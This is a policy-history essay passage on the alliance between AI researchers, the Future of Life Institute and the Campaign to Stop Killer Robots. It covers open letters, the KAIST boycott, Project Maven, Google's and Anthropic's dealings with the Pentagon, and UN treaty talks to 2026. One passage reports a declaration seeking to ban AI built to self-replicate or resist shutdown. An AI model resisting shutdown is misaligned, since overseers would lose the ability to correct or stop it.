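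Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* (2025) includes a new mission statement. On its website, the Campaign now says the laws and other norms it supports should keep people in control of force, oppose digital dehumanisation and limit the harm that automation does. Only the first purpose comes directly from its original demand. The Campaign wants people to reject autonomous killing in policing and border control as well as in war, and to challenge inequalities and oppression that technology makes worse, but the treaty it asks for is still about weapons.

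### FLI's call for limits on AI in general

FLI broadened its aims to cover more powerful AI. In an open letter in March 2023, it asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. That October, FLI and the youth organisation Encode Justice asked for three policies in the United States in a joint letter about "present harms and emerging threats".

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in autumn 2025. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence. They said governments should not lift it until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute has listed 134,015 signatures, nearly four times as many as for the 2015 letter on weapons.

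The proposed prohibition on superintelligence resembles a weapons ban, but it would let companies proceed if scientists found a safe method and the public agreed. The Campaign proposes no such conditions for weapons that target people, because it objects to a machine deciding to kill even if the machine never makes a mistake. FLI also wants to ban those weapons and calls them immoral, but its case against superintelligence depends much more on safety and public consent.

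In January 2026 a group met in New Orleans to write a broader set of principles, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Hardin (2026) announced it for FLI on 4 March in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, and described its supporters as faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions, progressive organisations and AI experts. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

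*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats, in slightly different words, the demand for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its supporters also want off-switches for powerful systems and a ban on AI designed to replicate itself or resist shutdown. Other principles deal with monopolies, children, jobs and chatbots that pretend to be human. In a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, published alongside the text, 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe.

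The Declaration also calls for "meaningful human control", a phrase Article 36 had introduced for weapons. Here it means that people should have the authority and ability to "understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". In 2015 FLI had treated the meaning of the phrase as a research question about weapons, and eleven years later it was using the phrase as a principle for all AI.

Another principle resembles HRW's argument about accountability. Whenever an AI system causes harm, the supporters want people to be able to find out why and who is responsible. They also say AI must not shield the people who deploy it from legal responsibility. HRW had worried about a commander whose weapon kills a family by mistake, while the Declaration mainly concerns companies and their executives.

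None of the principles specifically covers autonomous weapons. The closest one prohibits designing AI systems that can control weapons of mass destruction. Russell would presumably count a large enough swarm of armed drones as such a weapon, but diplomats normally use the term for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. FLI has not dropped the issue of autonomous weapons, and Anna Hehir, its head of military AI governance, endorsed the Declaration along with several FLI founders.

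Neither Stop Killer Robots nor any of the twelve organisations on its steering committee was on the Declaration's list of endorsers in May 2026. Their absence does not show that they disagreed with it, since much of the Declaration concerns families, schools and companies rather than weapons. Some people with a background in arms control endorsed it individually, including Gubrud, Russell, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the international campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

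At least one of the Campaign's leading members has nevertheless begun to discuss the advanced AI models that worry FLI. Amnesty International USA has published a joint statement on the use of AI in warfare that quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The statement also raises concerns about AI that works as intended, because it can speed up the whole process of finding and attacking targets. It denies that technical fixes, including guardrails in the models or a "purported 'human in the loop'", can at present prevent the deadly consequences.

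## Letters, pledges and boycotts by AI professionals after 2015

The statement Amnesty quoted came from a dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. AI professionals had used their standing to similar effect since 2017. Armies that want autonomous weapons need engineers, many of whom work for universities and technology companies, so the researchers and the Campaign could put pressure on employers as well as governments.

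### Letters to governments

On 21 August 2017, Toby Walsh released a new letter at the IJCAI conference in Melbourne. He had collected signatures from 116 founders of AI and robotics companies in 26 countries, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. The CCW's new Group of Governmental Experts had been due to meet for the first time that day, but the meeting was cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions. The letter, posted on the Future of Life Institute's website as *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), offered governments technical advice and asked them to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

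The letter does not use the word "ban", although the University of New South Wales press release announcing it said the founders wanted one. The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* has the word in its title but describes the letter as "more circumspect". The milder wording probably made the letter easier to sign. Until then, only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada, had formally called for a ban.

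The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had no part in collecting the signatures, but it made a more definite demand. It urged governments to start negotiating a new CCW protocol by the end of 2018, according to its *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots*. Human Rights Watch (2017) agreed with the founders about the danger of an arms race and told governments to stop "dithering". The experts met that November, but nine years later governments had still not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

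In *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Kerr, Bengio and three other Canadian researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Rich Sutton, asked Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to make Canada the twentieth country to support a ban and to work with other states on a treaty. More than 650 people signed the letter. The researchers reminded Trudeau that Canada had led the way on landmines under Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy, whom Trudeau's father had first appointed to the cabinet.

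Their main argument was moral. They wrote that weapons without meaningful human control were on "the wrong side of a clear moral line", which is closer to HRW's case than to Russell's. The letter does not mention the Campaign, but it asked Canada to act as the sponsor the Campaign badly needed. They seemed well placed to persuade Trudeau, whose government had just invested $125 million in AI research. But Canada was not among the 30 countries that FLI later listed as having endorsed a ban.

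### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 the South Korean university KAIST opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times reported that the partners would develop weapons able to find and eliminate targets without human control. Walsh and the Campaign each wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, and as far as Stuart Russell knew, neither got a reply. Russell says in Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* that Walsh waited two weeks before proposing a boycott.

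More than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Noel Sharkey and Lucy Suchman of ICRAC, the Campaign's academic founding member.

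The researchers also borrowed an argument from humanitarian disarmament. In notes attached to the letter, they pointed out that the Hanwha group made cluster munitions and that Norway's state pension fund had excluded it for that reason. South Korea has never joined the convention on cluster munitions, but the researchers could still use the stigma around these weapons to criticize a Korean university's partner. Hanwha Systems replied that its parent company made the munitions (Park, 2018, *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*).

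FLI publicised the boycott on 4 April, a few days before a CCW meeting. Shin quickly denied any intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots" and promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The signatories, by then 56, ended the boycott on 9 April, as Conn (2018) reported for FLI in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*.

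Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who had debated Steve Goose in Austin, found it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory. Crowder (2018), who repeated the remark in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, conceded that Arkin might have a point but doubted that anything milder would slow the development of autonomous weapons. Russell usually had misgivings about boycotts, but he supported this one because AI researchers had already shown that they broadly agreed about such weapons.

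The boycott produced a promise but did not stop the project, although the title of Hsu's article suggests that it did. KAIST told Park that it would keep working with Hanwha. The centre's four main tasks were a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, a training system for pilots and software for tracking objects. Engineers could use at least three of these in a weapon under close human control or in one under no human control. The boycotting researchers had no right to inspect the work, and Russell said only that they would have to keep an eye on it.

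KAIST has since moved further into military autonomy. By July 2025 it was running a research centre on military swarms, whose projects included combat by people and unmanned systems together. That month it agreed to set up another centre, for autonomous defence systems, with the missile maker LIG Nex1, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate*. This work shows how little KAIST's promise ruled out, though it does not prove that KAIST broke the promise, because a person may control a swarm.

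### Project Maven

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used image recognition to label objects in video from surveillance drones. Google said that people reviewed the flagged images and that its work was "for non-offensive purposes".

Mary Wareham wrote to Google's leaders for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) within days. She warned that software for identifying objects could easily become software for identifying targets. She also reminded them that Demis Hassabis and other staff of DeepMind, which Google owned, had signed the 2015 letter, and that DeepMind had endorsed a treaty in evidence to the British parliament. The Campaign could therefore use the researchers' signatures to put pressure on their employer. Wareham asked Google to explain its role in Maven, support a treaty and promise not to help develop fully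 autonomous weapons, but she did not ask it to leave the project.

More than 3,000 Google employees, and eventually over 4,000, signed a letter telling chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel a military project and promise never to build "warfare technology", according to The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018). In May 2018, Suchman, Peter Asaro and other academics wrote a letter supporting the employees. ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* had 1,179 signatures by late June, including those of Bengio and Walsh.

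The academics objected to Maven because it helped the United States to kill people with piloted drones. They expected worse once commanders trusted the software, because commanders would then be tempted to drop human review and drones could start killing automatically. In 2013 the Campaign's founders had deliberately left piloted drones out of their demand, but ICRAC's members were free to object to both piloted drones and autonomous weapons. They wanted Google to give up military technology altogether and support a ban on autonomous weapons.

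The Future of Life Institute invited its readers to sign the academics' letter. Its article *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* linked the letter to the successful boycott of KAIST and added its own argument that a company that helps an army with a harmless problem cannot ensure that nobody later uses the same program to kill.

In early June Google decided not to renew the Maven contract. A week later it published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Google staff sent the principles to Wareham and thanked her for her input, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Google, other companies must endorse ban*. Google's employees probably had much more influence than she did, because the company depended on their work and some had resigned. The Arms Control Association also saw the episode as a sign of employees' influence, but was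 unsure whether the principles would prevent another project like Maven.

The protest gave the Campaign new allies. In August 2018 Amr Gaber, a Google software engineer, spoke in a personal capacity at one of its briefings for CCW delegates, and a tech worker from Dublin spoke at another in November. The Campaign's *Rise of the tech workers* notes that Gaber was also worried about police use of the technology. The Campaign later took up this concern as part of its work on digital dehumanisation. Wareham also wrote to Amazon's Jeff Bezos, who had called autonomous weapons "genuinely scary", but received no reply.

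The Pentagon continued Maven, and the data company Palantir took over the work. City News Service reports that American forces have since used the system in air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

### The 2018 pledge

The 2015 letter asked governments for a treaty but did not ask its signatories to refuse weapons work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for that refusal in July 2018, when it released its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* at the IJCAI conference in Stockholm. Signatories promised not to help anyone develop, make, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons, and called on governments to pass laws against these weapons. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the day of the launch, according to Conn's (2018) *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*.

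FLI's pledge gave the moral reason first, that nobody should delegate to a machine the decision to take a life, and called the danger of an arms race a "powerful pragmatic argument". Campaigners could therefore sign it without setting aside their own reasons. Article 36 and the Campaign's New Zealand branch signed, as did Suchman and Mark Gubrud as individuals. The pledge refers readers to the Campaign's website. Sharkey told Verdict that support from so many companies would "help greatly" in the UN talks.

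Bengio hoped the pledge would shame companies that built the weapons. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, he pointed out that American companies had stopped making landmines even though the United States never joined the treaty against them. But that treaty had created much of the stigma around landmines, and the pledge had no treaty behind it. Most signatories also gave up very little by signing. They included universities, AI societies and start-ups with no plans to build such weapons, but none of the world's big arms manufacturers.

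The most important signatory was DeepMind, which signed as an organisation. Its three founders also signed individually, as did Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research.

### Google changes its mind

In February 2025 Google deleted the section of its principles that listed "AI applications we will not pursue", including weapons, as Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. Hassabis and a colleague explained the new policy in a post that described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as quoted in GPS Daily's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes*. The 2015 letter, which Hassabis signed, had warned against that sort of competition in weapons.

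Google had not necessarily broken the 2018 pledge. Its own principles had excluded weapons in general, whereas the pledge covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Google could now help with a piloted drone without DeepMind violating the pledge.

Stop Killer Robots accused Google's parent company, Alphabet, of having "reneged", and said political leaders should respond by creating international law on AI in weapons. FLI does not appear to have commented. No Tech for Apartheid, a group of workers who oppose Google's contracts with Israel, called the 2018 limits "specific concessions" that protesters had won and executives had now taken back. Google had already fired a number of the group's members in April 2024 after a protest, and the group said that no executive had talked to it about its concerns in three years, according to Fortune (2024).

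### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the next major dispute, a company's management resisted the government. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and had put its model, Claude, on classified networks before any competitor. It would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 27 February 2026 to drop these limits, according to *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026).

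Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline, but he did not ask for a ban. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) strongly supported using AI to defend democracies and thought that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. He objected that current models were not reliable enough, and he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. Russell had warned campaigners against relying on this kind of objection, because better technology would overcome it.

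The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic but did not adopt its reasoning. In the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark agreed that current systems were unpredictable, but wanted a worldwide prohibition "even if they could be made effective". He argued that such weapons threatened human dignity, could escalate conflicts and would give terrorists a cheap means of mass killing. He also said that people's safety should not depend on "a company's internal policy". Anthropic had changed one of its own policies that same week, loosening a separate promise about when it would stop training new models, according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026).

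The Campaign does not seem to have commented in its own name, but Human Rights Watch did. *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urged governments meeting in Geneva that week to push back by strengthening the draft treaty text. Its arguments mainly concerned civilians, accountability and bias. The two organisations gave different reasons, as usual, but both wanted law to replace the company's promise.

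Hegseth ordered officials to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for companies that might let foreign enemies into American systems. According to Human Rights Watch, he then quickly signed a deal with OpenAI that allowed "any lawful use" of its products. Tegmark had praised OpenAI that day for standing by the same principle as Anthropic. National security, business and technology leaders protested the designation in a letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation. They mainly defended a company's right to refuse, which is a much smaller demand than a treaty.

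### Why protest worked better in 2018

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Haydn Belfield (2020) of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tried to explain the early successes of this activism using two theories, one about experts and the other about employees.

Experts are more likely to persuade governments when they agree with one another, can reach decision-makers and get involved before policy is settled. Belfield thought AI researchers did well on all three. They went to the same few conferences, had access to ministers and diplomats, and had helped put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda. He admitted that this had not been enough to secure a ban.

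Employees have power when their employer would find it expensive to lose them. In 2018 some AI specialists with little experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year, which suggests they were scarce. Google also had to worry about its reputation because it sold to the public, whereas Palantir relied on large clients. Hassabis made a similar point in a 2019 interview, with which Belfield opens, when he advised researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disagreed with a company.

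Belfield expected experts to keep their access but was less sure they would stay united. He warned that those who favoured working with the military might become the more cohesive group. His warning looks prescient now that Hassabis defends Google's new policy and Amodei wants to arm democracies with AI. But the letter to Trudeau suggests that even a united group with excellent access may fail if a government has other reasons to refuse.

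Belfield's theory about employees is harder to test. Google's dismissals in 2024 seem to count against it, but the theory concerned scarce AI specialists, and the workers Google fired may have been easier to replace. The 2025 reversal is better evidence that the staff's power had weakened, or at least that executives feared it less.

The bigger problem is that a government can replace a company even when the company cannot replace its staff. Belfield wrote that employees, managers and the government must all agree before AI companies work on autonomous weapons. That is true within one company, but the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. Suppose five companies could do the job and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the Pentagon would find a supplier about two times out of three. It found Palantir after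 Google left Maven, and OpenAI after Anthropic refused.

In late 2018, Google employees were protesting against a censored search engine for China. Two of them, quoted by Belfield, complained that fighting one project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". A treaty on autonomous weapons would avoid this by binding the governments that buy them, and through national laws it could bind every supplier at once.

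Anthropic was unusually hard to replace because Claude was the only AI model on some of the Pentagon's classified systems. By Belfield's logic, this should have helped the company. According to Opinio Juris, it gave Anthropic some leverage but also made it vulnerable to pressure. Hegseth still ordered the designation and signed with OpenAI instead.

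## Shared work at the United Nations and the formal ties between the organisations

After July 2015 the AI researchers and the campaigners did different work at the United Nations, apparently without any formal agreement to divide it. The researchers were good at getting politicians' attention, while the campaigners knew which officials to see afterwards and what to ask them for. Reaching governments mattered because only they can negotiate a treaty that binds every buyer of autonomous weapons.

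### Who did what after the letter

In October 2015 Mary Wareham addressed the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It was the committee's first session since the researchers released their letter. Wareham mentioned AI experts only once, in a list of people who had endorsed a ban, alongside faith leaders and winners of the Nobel Peace Prize. She did not repeat the researchers' warning about an arms race.

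Most of her statement was about procedure. She said the CCW talks were "aiming too low and going too slow", and repeated her request for a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which CCW members could approve when they met on 13 November. The group would be open to NGOs and any interested state, and the UN would translate its main documents, so more countries could take part.

Her request failed at first, although the researchers' letter was less than four months old. CCW members held another informal meeting in 2016. Rosert and Sauer recount that the members created the expert group only at their review conference that December.

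Campaigners could also connect international publicity to decisions in their own countries. In January 2016 a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos agreed that governments should soon begin a diplomatic process to ban autonomous weapons. Mines Action Canada welcomed the panel's conclusion in a blog post that month, *2016* (2016), and pointed out that Canada's new government still had no published policy on the weapons. Two years later the United Nations Association of the UK, another member of the Campaign, used the signatures FLI had collected for its pledge against lethal autonomous weapons to put pressure on the British government. It reprinted the pledge and told readers that CCW experts would meet in Geneva that month and that Britain was among the states opposing a ban.

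The campaigners' other advantage was that they attended the meetings regularly. In *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, written for World Politics Review after the CCW's 2021 review conference, Charli Carpenter argued that their main aim in Geneva had never been to convert the governments that could veto a treaty. They went to find friendly governments that might one day host separate negotiations, and to get to know their diplomats at side events, in corridors and over coffee. A professor who visits only to speak on a panel has little chance to do this.

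The Stop Killer Robots coalition sponsored nine campaigners from eight countries to attend the August 2024 CCW meeting, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Between June 2024 and March 2025, it also gave its members $232,280 in small grants, which supported national work in 26 countries. Its research project, Automated Decision Research, tracks the positions of all 193 UN member states. This work gets little publicity, but campaigners need to know a government's position before they try to change it.

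The Campaign had its own technical experts in ICRAC, whose co-founder Peter Asaro is now the Campaign's vice-chair, so it did not rely only on outside researchers for scientific expertise. Russell and the other signatories of the 2015 letter added fame and numbers, and governments could not easily dismiss them as professional activists.

The two groups have been allies for more than a decade, but their record of joint events is rather short. Russell presented *Slaughterbots* at a Campaign event in Geneva in 2017, and Richard Moyes spoke for the Campaign on the panel that accompanied FLI's second film in 2021. More often the groups acted separately, with one publishing a letter and the other citing it. Neither has published an agreement dividing the work between them.

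### FLI's place outside the coalition

Rosert and Sauer gave the clearest statement on FLI's formal relationship with the campaign in May 2020, when they wrote that FLI was "not officially part of the campaign".

It is less clear whether FLI has joined since then, but it does not help run the coalition. The Campaign's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 list nine organisations on the steering committee, and its web page lists twelve, but FLI is on neither list. The 2025 report also describes work with parliamentarians, investors and religious leaders without mentioning FLI.

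The coalition had 301 member organisations by the end of 2025, most of which have no part in running it. An archived copy of Stop Killer Robots' *Member organisations* from November 2025 does not list FLI, but the copy is incomplete. It also lacks the main entries for Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, which both sit on the steering committee. The available evidence shows that FLI was outside the coalition in 2020, but not whether it has since joined as an ordinary member.

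FLI's position outside the Campaign probably suited both organisations. Max Tegmark could discuss a size limit with supporters of autonomous weapons, a compromise that would have embarrassed a member of a coalition demanding a total ban. The Campaign did not have to answer for FLI's views on superintelligence. Individuals such as Heather Roff moved between the groups fairly easily.

### Grants, donors and staff

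The one documented FLI grant clearly linked to a Campaign member is the 2015 grant to Roff for work with Article 36 on meaningful human control. FLI recommended $136,918, according to its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*. That was less than 2 percent of what it awarded that year. Roff was to lead the research, and Article 36 would "channel outputs directly into the international diplomatic community". The wider alliance divided its work the same way, with academics producing findings and NGOs taking them to diplomats.

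FLI does not state how much of this money, if any, went to Article 36. Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) names the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, as a funder of the grant programme in addition to Elon Musk.

Human Rights Watch was at one time the Campaign's fiscal sponsor, meaning that it accepted donations on the coalition's behalf. Mines Action Canada later managed the Campaign's money and staff. The Campaign began operating as an independent Swiss association in August 2025 and recorded income of about 1.2 million Swiss francs by the end of December, according to its annual report for that year.

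Most of the Campaign's funding in 2025 came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva. The Campaign's website lists two other donors, the canton and the city of Geneva. The foundation is an umbrella organisation that helps others give money away, and the Campaign does not say whose money the foundation passed on. FLI or one of its supporters could be among those donors, but nothing in the published accounts suggests it.

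FLI's own records do not settle the question either, because its *2025 Grants* describes only some of the grants it made that year. The safest conclusion is that FLI once funded a project involving a leading Campaign member, and that no published record shows it funding the Campaign itself.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has meanwhile built up its own work on autonomous weapons, with staff such as Anna Hehir and Emilia Javorsky. It publishes a guide for diplomats and a monthly newsletter, runs a separate website about the weapons, and keeps a database of those that companies are developing and selling. The database complements the Campaign's research project, which mainly follows governments rather than manufacturers. The newsletter and the guide overlap more with the Campaign's work.

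FLI now has more than 35 full-time staff. The Campaign's website lists five staff and a consultant, although hundreds of people work for its member organisations. These figures overstate FLI's strength on autonomous weapons, because most of its staff work on other issues. During the week of the November 2026 CCW conference, FLI also published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

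### Taking the issue to the General Assembly

After the 2021 review conference failed to agree on negotiations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage. In a press release from Amnesty International UK, Amnesty's Verity Coyle called for committed governments to lead "an external process" like those that had produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Moyes, then coordinating the Campaign, also called on the majority to lead.

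The Campaign was hopeful that treaty negotiations would start in 2022, and Carpenter predicted that governments would hold their next talks about a treaty somewhere other than Geneva. Both were too optimistic. CCW experts met in Geneva again in 2022 and agreed a report with no rules on autonomous weapons. The Campaign told members that the CCW was deadlocked.

No government offered to host treaty negotiations, so supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and gives no member a veto. Its resolutions do not create binding law on weapons, but it can open negotiations on a treaty, as it did before the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

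The Campaign then lobbied governments to submit those views. Fifty-eight did so, and by Automated Decision Research's count, 47 of them supported some form of prohibition or regulation. The coalition was built for this sort of work. Campaigners who already knew the responsible officials might persuade dozens of foreign ministries to write submissions before a deadline, which an open letter from AI researchers could not have done.

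In April 2024 Austria hosted a conference in Vienna, which the Campaign calls the largest international meeting on autonomous weapons outside the UN. More than 1,000 people came, and 144 states sent representatives. The Campaign worked with the Austrian government to encourage countries to attend, and held its own forum for NGOs with 38 speakers, including Jody Williams and Austria's chief disarmament diplomat, Alexander Kmentt. FLI also took part, and its website has a photograph of Javorsky attending a panel. The Austrian chair ended the conference with a summary that committed its supporters to new international law. Only 40 states had endorsed it by the time of the Campaign's annual report.

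The same month, Sierra Leone hosted the first meeting of African governments on autonomous weapons, with support from the Campaign, which had members in West Africa. At the meeting, members of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, called for a binding treaty. FLI had staff in the United States and Europe, and its published work contains little regional organising of this kind.

In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a second General Assembly resolution, which set up consultations in New York the following May. Ninety-six states attended. The Campaign sponsored 19 campaigners, and Wareham and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch gave three statements in two days, on law, humanitarian concerns and ethics. The coalition also held a side event on human rights, with speakers from Amnesty and the Red Cross. In its account of the consultations, the Campaign mentions academics and people from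 industry but does not say whether FLI or any of the 2015 signatories took part.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide based on interviews with 14 campaigners, calls the consultations a success for supporters of a treaty. The clinic has written reports with Human Rights Watch for years, so it is hardly neutral. The consultations let campaigners discuss human rights and policing, which fit awkwardly into a convention about warfare. However, the guide acknowledges that opposition from some states prevented a second round in New York in 2026.

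The Campaign and Austria organised another side event in New York that October. ICRAC, Privacy International and the Red Cross each provided a speaker, so the Campaign still had a panel with technical expertise without FLI's help.

In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a third resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, about as broad a majority as a year earlier. Its supporters asked CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", which sent the issue back to the convention, where a single government could block it. Stop Killer Robots responded by asking states to start negotiations at the 2026 review conference "with all those who are willing to do so", wording that left open a treaty without the governments that objected.

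### The November 2026 conference

The two organisations wanted the same decision from the review conference. In August, Stop Killer Robots wrote that states "must mandate negotiations on a legal instrument". In September, FLI co-sponsored a New York forum with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Ministers and UN officials there called for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin in November.

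Besides supplying experts and publicity, FLI could now bring ministers together, which mainly the humanitarian organisations had done before. FLI did not name the Campaign among the sponsors, but campaigners may still have attended.

A week before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted members to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

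According to the Guardian's account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the talks broke down shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. Members agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. Under this wording, any government can still prevent the result from becoming law.

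FLI reacted angrily that day in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), where Tegmark called the result an "empty agreement" and urged frustrated governments to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He did not name a forum, though "assembly" suggests the General Assembly. He also said that slaughterbots were already killing innocent civilians and reaching "bad actors", but gave no examples. The Campaign had been more careful in August, when it wrote that armies were deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine and discussed reports of harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza separately, under military AI in general.

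The conference also failed by the standards of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty and did not get one. After the experts' last session in September, the Campaign had published an article headed *Nothing less than negotiations*. The result still has some value to the campaigners, because governments will keep working on a text that already contains some of the controls they want.

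Tegmark's advice would be unsurprising from a veteran of the landmine campaign, but it is more surprising from the co-founder of an institute that has warned since 2015 about an arms race between major powers. The United States and Russia would probably stay out of a treaty negotiated elsewhere, so the treaty would do little to stop that race. Tegmark may have concluded that a treaty without those countries is better than waiting for them indefinitely. FLI does not discuss this trade-off in its statement.

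The landmine precedent is also weaker than it was when the Campaign began. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing national security. If governments that feared Russia left an established treaty, some may hesitate to join a new one that Russia rejects.

### How much the researchers influenced the talks

The Campaign has a stronger claim than the researchers' letter to have put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda. CCW members agreed to discuss them 20 months before the letter. Rosert and Sauer found that governments almost unanimously credited civil society, represented by the Campaign. Sauer belongs to ICRAC and might sympathise with the Campaign, but he and Rosert were criticising its strategy at the time. They could also point to official statements, especially from countries in the global South, that acknowledged the Campaign's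 influence on the talks.

Haydn Belfield credited AI researchers with helping to put the subject on the agenda. The dates support this claim if he meant ICRAC's academics and the scientists who signed its 2013 statement, but not if he meant the much larger group that signed in 2015.

The 2015 letter's effect on talks that were already under way is harder to judge. The expert group that Wareham had asked for came 17 months after the letter, at a review conference that members hold every five years anyway. Some diplomats may have taken the subject more seriously because leading AI researchers did. But no government appears to have said publicly that the letter changed its position, and the campaigners were lobbying the same officials throughout.

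France shows how hard it is to separate the causes. In 2018 UNA-UK counted it among the powerful states opposing a ban. In September 2025 France and Germany were among 42 states that said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the CCW draft, and four more joined by November. This was a smaller commitment than supporting a ban. Between 2018 and 2025 the Campaign had also dropped its demand for a total ban, which made its position much easier for a military power to accept. President Macron had already told *Wired* in 2018 that he was "dead against" letting machines make the decision to kill. AI researchers, campaigners, his own officials or French voters may have influenced him.

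The alliance may also have had a drawback. Carpenter wrote that activists found disagreements about their objectives and moral reasoning harder to resolve in this campaign than in earlier ones, and that reluctant governments could exploit them. Her examples were whether to focus on protecting civilians or on defending a right not to be killed by a machine, and whether to ban all autonomous weapons or only those that target people. She did not blame FLI or the AI researchers, and some of these disagreements existed inside the Campaign before they arrived. She also did not identify a government that changed its position because the activists disagreed.

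Expert testimony has helped to change a major power's position before. After the Red Cross held expert meetings on blinding lasers, the United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for one, though it could easily do without those weapons.

The researchers' appeal to the major powers' self-interest has not persuaded the United States or Russia, which both still opposed negotiations in 2026. Most of the governments that voted for the General Assembly's resolutions had faced years of lobbying by the coalition in their own capitals.
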